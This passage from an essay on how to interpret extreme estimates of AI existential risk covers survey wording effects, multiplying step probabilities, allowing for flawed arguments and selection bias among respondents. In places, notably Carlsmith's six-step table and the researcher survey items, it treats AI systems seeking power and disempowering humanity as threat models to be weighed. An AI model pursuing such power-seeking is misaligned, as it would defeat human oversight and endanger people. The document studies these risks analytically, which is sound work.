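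In a whole panel, the number of outliers also matters. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) proves that outliers lose all their influence if the errors have tails of a particular, very heavy kind and the ordinary observations outnumber both the high outliers and the low ones, each counted separately. A panel with seven ordinary estimates, two very high ones and one very low one meets the second condition, but a panel with four ordinary estimates, four very high ones and two very low ones doesn't, because it has as many very high estimates as ordinary ones. In that case, we can't tell from the estimates alone which of those two groups is wrong.

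These proofs describe the limit in which outliers move infinitely far away. Estimates of p(doom) other than exactly 0% or 100% are only finitely far away, so a model with heavy-tailed errors shrinks their influence without removing it. O'Hagan and Pericchi add that the results don't yet extend to models as complex as those statisticians routinely use. The theorems can't give a cut-off beyond which an estimate of AI risk stops counting.

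### Which tail is heavier

The statistics leaves open the factual question of whether people misjudge a risk by several powers of ten more often than a risk differs from the prior by that much. Statisticians who study priors recommend some humility about them. Gagnon (2021) examines regression models in which an expert's prior opinion conflicts with the data, and describes heavy-tailed priors as the usual way to resolve the conflict in favour of the data. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, call conventional light-tailed priors "dogmatic", and point out that earlier evidence may reveal much about a prior's centre and spread but very little about its tails, which decide the result when the prior and the data conflict.

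A clinical trial produces data that can correct the prior, but the past offers little such help with existential catastrophe. Suppose that ten earlier technologies each carried some risk of extinction and humanity survived them all. The chance of surviving all ten would be 99% if each risk was 0.1%, and 35% if each was 10%. The record would therefore favour the lower figure by less than three to one, and by even less if we allow for the fact that nobody would be here to compile it if one of the ten had caused extinction. So past catastrophes, and their absence, cannot show how often the true risk of a new technology differs by several powers of ten from what most people believed.

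The tail of the errors is easier to study, because researchers can check how often people misread questions, misplace decimal points or contradict themselves. Evidence that such mistakes are common would favour the column in which distant reports lose their influence, but a decision-maker would still need to compare the error tail with the prior's tail. The error tail also depends on who gave the estimate. A careful analyst who has published every step of an argument has a lighter error tail than an anonymous respondent who typed a number into a form, so the same extreme figure should be treated differently depending on which of them gave it.

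Heavy tails are plausible both for the errors in a report and for the decision-maker's prior beliefs about the risk. People make large mistakes when estimating small probabilities, and a technology without precedent could be far more dangerous, or far safer, than its observers think. If the two tails are equally heavy and the report is far enough from the decision-maker's original estimate, the resulting beliefs have two peaks, one near the original estimate and one near the report. The average falls between them, at a value less likely than either peak, so a range that includes both peaks describes these beliefs better than a single number does.

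### The restaurant bill

Philosophers have asked a related question about two people who disagree despite having the same evidence and similar ability. In the best-known case, from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), five friends split a restaurant bill with a 20% tip. You work out in your head that each share is $43, but a friend who is just as good at mental arithmetic gets $45. Christensen concludes that you should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

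In another version, the friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks you may then keep your answer almost unchanged. This seems to justify discarding extreme estimates, so the reasons for it matter.

Confidence alone doesn't justify the dismissal. Christensen shows this with a lottery of a million tickets. Each ticket carries three six-digit numbers, and their sum is the number entered in the draw. You add up the numbers on your friend's ticket, compare the sum with the winning number and find no match. You are more than 99.9999% sure that the ticket lost. Your friend then does the same sum and says the ticket won. If your friend isn't joking, your confidence should fall a lot.

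By Bayes' rule, an extreme claim can overcome an extreme prior, but only when careless or insincere claims of the same kind are very rare. Suppose you and a friend each add up the numbers on a lottery ticket that had a one-in-a-million chance of winning. You get a losing total, but your friend reports the winning one. If each of you gets one sum in 100 wrong, and a wrong sum matches the winning number about once in a million times, your friend will mistakenly report a win about once in 100 million cases. That is rare enough for the report to offset both the million-to-one odds and your own sum, so the chance that the ticket won is close to 50%. But if your friend falsely claims a win as a joke once in 1,000 times, the chance is only about one in 100,000.

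The $450 answer is different because you have a common-sense check, that a share can't exceed the total, which is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. You have no reason to think that your friend applied it. If you had got $450 yourself, the check would have made you reject it. Christensen therefore thinks that the dismissal respects a rule that became known as Independence: when you judge how far to trust someone who disagrees with you, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning that led you to your side of the dispute. You would break the rule if you argued that your friend is wrong because the answer is $43, but not if you argued that you checked your answer by a far more reliable method than your friend appears to have used.

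Elga reaches a similar verdict about a bill on which you get $28 and a friend gets $280. Elga asks how likely you would have thought it, before doing the sum, that you would be right if the two of you disagreed and you found your friend's answer insane. Normally you would have thought it very likely. But if your friend finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has had to back down in about half of your past disputes of this kind, then Elga thinks the apparent absurdity of your friend's answer gives you no reason to favor your own, and you should treat the two as equally likely.

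Other philosophers dispute these explanations. Bogardus (2009) agrees that we should normally give an equal's opinion the same weight as our own, but finds both Christensen's and Elga's accounts of the exceptions inadequate. Jennifer Lackey, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, rejects Independence. In Lackey's example, a colleague denies that two plus two is four. Lackey holds that your belief is so well supported that you can conclude something has gone wrong with the colleague, partly because you know more about your own alertness and sincerity than about anyone else's. Christensen (2018) concedes that the idea behind Independence is problematic in several ways. Nearly everyone accepts that we may dismiss such answers, but they disagree about why.

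### Whether the argument reaches p(doom)

A few checks on p(doom) work much like the restaurant total, because sceptics and pessimists can agree that someone has made a mistake even if they agree on nothing about AI. Someone who gives 10% for human extinction by 2100 and 5% for existential catastrophe by the same date has made a mistake, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. So has someone who gives a higher probability of catastrophe by 2050 than by 2100.

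The well-known extreme estimates, 99.99% and 0.00002%, pass such checks. Neither breaks a rule of probability, so anyone who calls one of them absurd needs another reason. A sceptic may say that near-certain doom can't be right because humanity has survived every technology it has invented. The pessimist will answer that none of those technologies was more capable than its inventors. Much of their disagreement is about whether the record of survival applies to a technology that is. A pessimist, in turn, may say that nobody could know enough about an unbuilt technology to justify odds of one in five million. The sceptic will reply that we are rightly that sure that countless imagined dangers won't happen, and will count AI doom among them. In both exchanges, the supposed common-sense check is a premise of one side's argument, so using it violates Independence.

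Elga's complication also applies. Each side finds the other's numbers bizarre, as the reaction to Thorstad's estimate showed, and they have no history of settled disputes about human extinction that would show whose sense of absurdity is more reliable.

In a later paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen considers how far the permission extends. In one example, you work out the bill on paper, check it several ways on a calculator and get $43 every time, but your friend, who seems to have been just as careful, reports $45. You can reasonably suspect that your friend is joking or unwell, because two people who use such a reliable method almost never disagree sincerely. Christensen warns that this reasoning doesn't carry over to ordinary controversies, where people disagree so often that a disagreement is no sign that anything strange has happened to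 one of them. Even superforecasters disagree widely about AI risk, so a distant estimate isn't surprising enough to justify that suspicion. Lackey's more permissive view is little help either, because nobody's p(doom) is nearly as well supported as the belief that two plus two is four.

Elga defends holding firm in a different way, using the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she has a reason to trust Beth less on abortion. If Ann tries to set aside her views on all these questions, she has too little left to judge Beth's reliability. People who argue about p(doom) are often in Ann's position. They disagree about whether AI systems will pursue their own goals, whether these systems can improve themselves, and whether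 a good record on short-term questions is any guide to a question about 2100, so each side can reasonably discount the other by its own standards.

That may excuse Ann, but it doesn't help a government that has to set a plausible range and has no settled outlook on AI. If it uses one side's standards to dismiss the other, it has already chosen between them. A case from Christensen fits the government better. The evidence supports a probability of 20%, one person correctly says 20%, and an equally able person says 80%. Christensen argues that the first person should move to 50%, because a respected colleague's dissent is a sign of a possible mistake. A third person who also reads the evidence as supporting 20% should end up below 50%, because one colleague agrees with them and the other disagrees. Likewise, an official who has studied the arguments about AI can give some weight to their own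 assessment, while an official who hasn't can rely only on other people's estimates.

Some grounds for distrust carry over from the restaurant case because they concern the person or the method and require no view about AI. Christensen gives the example of a parent who is sure their child is the best violinist in the school. We can discount this opinion without hearing the child play, because we know parents overrate their children. A decision-maker can similarly ask whether someone has built a career on warning about AI or on selling it, whether they misread the question, and whether their answers contradict one another. These questions apply equally to estimates of 95% and 0.0001%.

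## Checking an extreme number for error

An estimate may be extreme because of how the question was worded, because the speaker had a different event in mind, because of a slip, or because the reasoning was faulty. It makes sense to check for them in that order, since only the last check takes much knowledge of AI.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction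 from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than in the first survey.

Most of these people probably had no number in mind, so the form influenced their answers. A box for percentages encourages answers between 1 and 99, while a list with examples about lightning and presidents encourages answers in the thousands or millions. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Commenters on the results suggested separating the two effects by giving rare examples as percentages and everyday examples as odds.

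We don't know how much this effect applies to specialists. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought it had affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had views on the topic and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, their medians for AI extinction would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and the gap between the groups would almost disappear.

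The best evidence on specialists comes from the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked everyone the last question in the table and gave each of the other three to a different random group.

| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
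| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same with no deadline, through human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to outperform humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the third outcome can't be more likely than the first, but its median was twice as high. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error and the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The last question had the lowest mean, perhaps because respondents had to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, which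 left less for the worst.

Rewording the question changed the researchers' median answer by at most a factor of two, but no version asked for odds. Grace and colleagues think examples of rare events would be unlikely to lower the answers radically, but their evidence is indirect, since it rests on the higher numbers given by the researchers who had thought most about AI risk.

Newer surveys haven't settled the matter. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People with very different p(doom)s could share that opinion about policy.

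The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how small changes to a question can accumulate. The organisers took the first question in the table, added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", and had the audience choose from bands instead of typing a number. The audience's mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. Much of that gap probably reflects who attended, but the new wording and format are also possible causes, and nobody can separate these causes afterwards.

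An interviewer can check for a wording effect by asking the same person for the estimate both as a percentage and as odds. Someone who answers 5% should also be willing to say "one in 20" and to rank the risk above a one-in-100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. If the answer changes by a factor of 1,000 between formats, it was mostly noise. This check casts doubt on both tiny estimates and estimates of a few per cent, but less on an estimate of 99.99%, since neither format leads people toward such a number.

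### Event, deadline and condition

Two estimates may differ because they are about different outcomes. People use "doom" loosely, which affects even well-known estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a halt to avoid extinction, cites estimates of 20% from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and 10–25% from Amodei. Both men were talking about things going catastrophically wrong, which need not mean that everyone dies.

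The severity of the event being forecast can affect an estimate more than disagreement between experts does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Someone who gives a 60% chance of "an AI disaster" may therefore agree entirely with someone who says 1%, because they may be forecasting events of different severity.

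Some estimates have no deadline. Klainerman cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time horizon. A constant risk of 1% a year compounds to 50% after 69 years and to 99.99% after about 917. Someone considering the whole future can therefore be nearly certain of extinction while assuming a yearly risk that many moderates would accept. People may also ignore a deadline they are given. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the researchers' median at 5% and lowered their mean by less than two points. Either they expect almost all of the risk to fall within a century, or they paid little attention to the phrase.

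An estimate's conditions are easily lost when someone repeats it. Klainerman also cites a news report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Suppose the chance of getting neither were 20%, and the risk with either one were 5%. The unconditional estimate would then be 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5%, or 18%. Two people can also agree on how dangerous AI is at a given pace of progress but reach different estimates because they disagree about the pace. Suppose both accept the 2026 panel's medians for 2100, 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid, and think that progress must be one or the other. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance will then estimate the risk at 2.8%, and someone who gives it a 90% chance will estimate 9.2%.

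People often give near-zero estimates without saying whether they assume that anyone will try to prevent the catastrophe. Someone might put the risk from a large asteroid near zero because they expect engineers to deflect it. That estimate wouldn't show that work on deflection is unnecessary. Similarly, if a low p(doom) depends on companies and governments continuing to work on safety, it can't justify stopping that work.

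### Zeros, slips and contradictions

Someone who answers zero may mean one in a million or one in a quadrillion. If the form accepts only whole percentages, they may even mean 0.4%, which is slightly above the superforecasters' median. An interviewer can ask whether the chance is above or below one in a million, then one in a billion, and so on until the person hesitates. If nobody can ask, a reader can conclude only that the person found the risk too small to be worth a more exact number.

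Careless answers also cluster at the ends of the scale, even among specialists. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much less progress the field would have made over the past decade with half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort. They received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question. For example, anyone who thought it asked how much progress would remain would have answered 100% when they meant 0%. Similarly, someone whose p(doom) is 1% would answer 99% if they gave the chance of avoiding catastrophe instead. A reader can spot this mistake when the person's written reasons don't fit the number, so an estimate that comes with reasons is easier to check.

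Contradictions between one person's answers are the clearest sign of error. Some are obvious, such as a higher probability for an earlier deadline than for a later one, but others take a little arithmetic to find. An overall probability can't be lower than the probability under some condition multiplied by the chance that the condition holds. Suppose someone gives 0.2% for extinction by AI, and 1% for the same event if AI can replace human labour by 2070. Those answers imply at most a 20% chance that AI can do so by 2070. If the person gave that a 60% chance when asked directly, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

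Groups of careful people also give similarly conflicting answers. In the 2023 survey, one random group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The two milestones sound nearly the same, but in the combined forecasts the first had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and the second by 2116. Anyone who expects danger only from machines that capable would give a very different p(doom) for 2100 depending on which milestone they had in mind.

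If two of a person's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but not necessarily the extreme one. It is best to point out the conflict to the person, who may keep the extreme number and change the other.

### Multiplying many steps

Estimates near zero often come from breaking a catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities. The best-known decomposition of AI risk is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, where the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six steps by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. The survey of 42 forum readers was based on the same steps.

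| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI systems that can plan strategically and act on their plans becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% |
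| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. Among the reviewers' own estimates, Thorstad's 0.00002% was the lowest, while Nate Soares gave more than 77%.

The highest of these totals is nearly four million times the lowest, but the disagreement at each step looks much smaller. Six steps of about 96% each give 77%, six of 61% give Carlsmith's 5%, and six of 7.6% give one in five million. A person can therefore reach a very low total without using an extreme number at any step, and a modest bias at each step becomes a large one when the steps are multiplied. If the right figure for every step were 90%, the total would be 53%, but someone who lowered each one to 70% out of caution would get 12%.

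The more serious mistake is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose it is equally likely that AI is hard to control, in which case each of six steps has a 90% chance, or easy to control, in which case each has a 10% chance. Considered alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But the steps tend to happen together, and the true probability is

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ = 26.6%

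which is 17 times higher. If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the probability of the second step should rise from 50% to 82%. Carlsmith's method allows for this by asking about each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. A respondent who answers every question afresh loses that protection.

In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't refute a 2% forecast, but a candidate who survives the first few stages has shown unusual strength, so his chances at later stages should be higher.

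Sceptics can fairly reply that decomposition corrects an error in the other direction. A detailed story of catastrophe may feel more likely than it is because each event leads naturally to the next. The AI researchers' higher median for the narrower outcome fits that pattern. Multiplying the probabilities is sound as long as each one takes the earlier steps into account. To test a low estimate, we can ask the forecaster to assume the first four steps have happened and estimate the fifth again. If the new estimate is much higher, the original product was too low.

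A list of steps also covers only one route to catastrophe, and some people may never have considered the others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a flawless multiplication gives the risk only on the assumption that the argument behind it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

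P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. An expert's report supplies only P(X | A). In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, so the risk is about 1,000 times higher than the report's figure.

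Flaws of this kind are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a model of biomedical retractions which suggests that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Experts in the hard sciences also overlook important factors. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

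Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from a collider in the United States below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far more than the risk it was meant to measure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the physicist's reasoning had a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and the collider had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing disaster in that case, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times the physicist's upper limit.

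The American case also supports the sceptics. After the collider had run for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. It had relied on the Earth's survival so far without accounting for how only survivors can check the record. When they repaired the argument, their new limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion per year. A faulty argument can have a true conclusion, so how much a flaw matters depends on P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest term to estimate.

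Thorstad's estimate of one in five million is consistent with the formula only if the chance that the argument for safety is flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is, is no more than one in five million. A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw and a one-in-5,000 risk if there is one would just meet that limit. A sceptic who counts AI doom among merely imagined dangers could defend the one-in-5,000 figure, since refuting one argument against such a danger does little to make it likely. Someone who would adopt the AI researchers' median of 5% if the argument proved flawed can't hold an estimate as low as Thorstad's. A second argument for safety helps if it would fail for different reasons. Two independent arguments that each have a 1% chance of being wrong have a one-in-10,000 chance of both being wrong.

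The correction also works at the other end of the scale. The table assumes a 10% chance that the argument fails and a 5% risk of existential catastrophe if it does.

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Estimate after allowing for failure |
|---|---|
| 0.00002% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 45.5% |
| 99.99% | 90.5% |

Allowing for the chance of error barely changes estimates in the middle, but it moves those near 0% or 100% a long way inwards. This is a reason to correct extreme estimates regardless of how many people disagree with them. It doesn't apply to estimates that already allow for error, so authors should say whether theirs do.

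### When one premise carries the conclusion

People with near-certain estimates often point out that there are many routes to catastrophe. If there are five independent routes, each with a 60% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 99%. But suppose all five depend on the same premise, such as that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own, and that premise has a 70% chance of being true. Each route can still have a 60% chance overall, but the total can't exceed 70%, because every route fails if the premise is false. Treating these routes as independent therefore makes the estimate too high. The same mistake makes an estimate too low when catastrophe requires every step in a chain to happen and the steps share a premise.

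Many AI researchers doubt premises that often appear in arguments for doom. Grace and colleagues asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do nearly all research speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent gave the argument for it a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. The survey also asked about 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and the median respondent thought only one of them, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not. These researchers could be wrong, but anyone who is nearly certain of doom because of such a premise should explain why they are far more confident in it than the researchers are.

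Overlooking ways to avoid catastrophe causes the same kind of error. An estimate of 99.99% leaves one chance in 10,000 for all of them together, including those that nobody has thought of. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance of working, at least one would work 9.6% of the time, and the probability of catastrophe could not exceed 90.4%. Government action is an obvious candidate. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

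Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence forever would require software that never fails, and compares such software to a perpetual motion machine. On this view, ways of avoiding catastrophe only postpone it. This is a coherent reason to be nearly certain of catastrophe over an unlimited future, but a much weaker reason to expect it by 2100. The argument also assumes that a single failure would be fatal and that nobody will stop building such systems.

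Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an outcome can be predictable even when the route to it isn't, just as a beginner playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without foreseeing its moves. They also reject the demand to list possible ways to survive and give each a small chance, which they see as the multiplication error in reverse. In their view, survival requires many things to go right, including making the first superintelligence safe without a chance to learn from failure.

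The chess comparison works because we already know that the program is far stronger and is trying to win. For AI, those are two of the disputed premises. Independent ways of avoiding catastrophe would add up as in the calculation above, but pessimists can fairly reply that several of them, such as better safety techniques and better testing, might all fail for the same reason. The possibility of a ban doesn't count against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. To check a near-certain estimate, we can ask the person who holds it which premise would lower it most if false, and how likely that premise is to be true. Someone who gives the premise a 95% chance of being true, and would put the risk at 5% if it were false, can't consistently put the overall risk above 95.25%.

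### Whether the middle is any better founded

All these checks assume that an estimate with no errors would tell us something. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, deny this. Forecasters can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. They can derive it from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. Otherwise they can only guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". If they are right, the estimates left after discarding the highest and lowest are no better founded than the ones discarded. Even the middle half of the estimates from the tournament's AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

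They also argue that a forecaster's good record can't show whether their extreme estimates are accurate. In a thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster who rates every one-in-a-million danger at 1% would look almost perfect on ordinary questions.

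Harford (2026) argues in *The problem with P(doom)* that forecasts of human extinction are hard to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting rigorous by fixing the event and the deadline and then waiting, but this method is little use when the event would kill everyone. Harford adds that people often make predictions to get attention or make conversation, and that even an accurate number may not help anyone decide what to do. For example, a maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking whether the demand would be for mainframes or laptops. Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller AI disasters, which people can observe and which may provide evidence about larger ones.

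These criticisms are largely right about precision. The checks in this section cannot turn an estimate of 3% into a measurement, and the difference between 3% and 5% is probably meaningless. But governments have to act without measurements in other fields too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned of disaster before the 1986 launch. It argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the choices.

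An estimate's unreliability also gives no reason to prefer a lower number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a six-sided die. If you have seen three sides and only one has a star, the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, because anywhere from none to all three of the unseen sides could have stars. Knowing less about the die would widen this range in both directions.

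Equal doubt in both directions raises the average estimate of a small risk. Suppose an official's best guess is 1%, but the official learns that the odds are equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low. The three possible values are then 0.1%, 1% and 9.2%, which average 3.4%. If the official had started at 99%, the same doubt would have lowered the average to 96.6%.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay made a similar point by asking how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

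Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That principle is about what governments may do, so someone can accept it and still treat 10% as an open possibility. They also argue that the estimates tend to be too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to become forecasters or join the field. If that is true, it would favour the low end of the range, but unreliability alone does not.

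## Allowing for who gives estimates and whose are heard

An estimate can pass every check for error and still mislead because of how it reached the reader. People choose whether to work on AI risk, answer a survey or give a number, and journalists choose which numbers to print. These choices produce selection, a systematic difference between the estimates a reader sees and the ones people hold. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection makes the risk look higher than it is. Some of it does, but selection can also make the risk look lower or overrepresent both very high and very low estimates.

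### Entering the field and answering the survey

People who think the risk is high are more likely to work on it. Suppose that, of 1,000 researchers, 100 put the risk at 30% and the other 900 put it at 1%. If one in five of the worried researchers and one in 100 of the others go into AI safety, the field will have 20 people who say 30% and nine who say 1%. The field's median estimate will be 30%, although the median for all 1,000 is 1%. The 25% median at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

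Worried people also answer surveys more readily. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–13 survey that asked four groups about the long-run effects of machines able to do most human jobs. The groups that gave the highest probabilities of existential catastrophe also had the highest response rates.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
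|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at conferences on human-level AI | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |

The reported mean for all respondents was 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers it to about 12%. Concern may not be the only reason response rates differed, because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences and many participants knew them.

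People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk can give much higher estimates than AI researchers do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, reports on an event at Harvard in March 2026 where Soares discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate beforehand was in the 40–60% band, against 5% for the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Besides self-selection and changes to the question, Kestin and Soares give two other possible reasons for the gap: differences between the two populations and more than two years of progress in AI. They add that AI researchers may be a selected group too, because their choice of career could bias their estimates downwards.

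They also asked, in the same words as two earlier polls, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Wording can't explain this gap, so it must come from who answered and when. Long study doesn't explain the audience's high estimates either, since attendees who knew little about the subject started with estimates similar to those of self-described experts.

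The survey of AI researchers is harder to dismiss on these grounds. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15% of those invited had responded, and that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey. In the worst case, if everyone who didn't respond would have put the chance of existential catastrophe below 5%, the share of invited researchers who put it at 5% or above could be as low as about 7.5%.

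The *FAQ* that Grace wrote for AI Impacts, the organisation that ran the survey, gives reasons to think the truth is far from that worst case. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which means few people left when they saw the questions about extinction. The median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and who can hardly have taken part out of concern about AI risk.

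This evidence gives more reason to trust the median than the extremes. About 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject. That is too few to move the median much, but they could still have supplied many of the highest estimates.

### Declining to give a number

People who think the risk is negligible may see no point in estimating it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI research, told Müller and Bostrom that he wouldn't think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that someone will build machines able to outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning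 researcher, took part but later regretted it.

Refusals like these raise the recorded estimates. Suppose 50 researchers put the risk at 10% and another 50 put it at practically zero. If 30 of the second group refuse to answer, the mean rises from 5% to 7.1% and the median from 5% to 10%. If all 50 refuse, no estimates near zero are recorded, and a reader may conclude that nobody thinks the risk is that low.

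We don't know how common such refusals are. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of their non-respondents by email, but only three answered. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did, but three people are too few to tell. When AI Impacts asked people who had declined its 2024 survey why, 12 replied, and two of them mentioned objections to the effects of such research. Others ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to their views on risk. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told Scientific American that she generally doesn't respond when strangers email to ask for more work.

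High estimates can go unrecorded too. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% in a 2020 survey of safety researchers because they expected reputable colleagues to say 10%. The commenter gave their honest estimate anyway, but others may have lowered theirs. In *Is It So Much to Ask*, Dickens (2025) relays a report that some Metaculus forecasters have joked about betting low on extinction because nobody will be around to score them if they are wrong.

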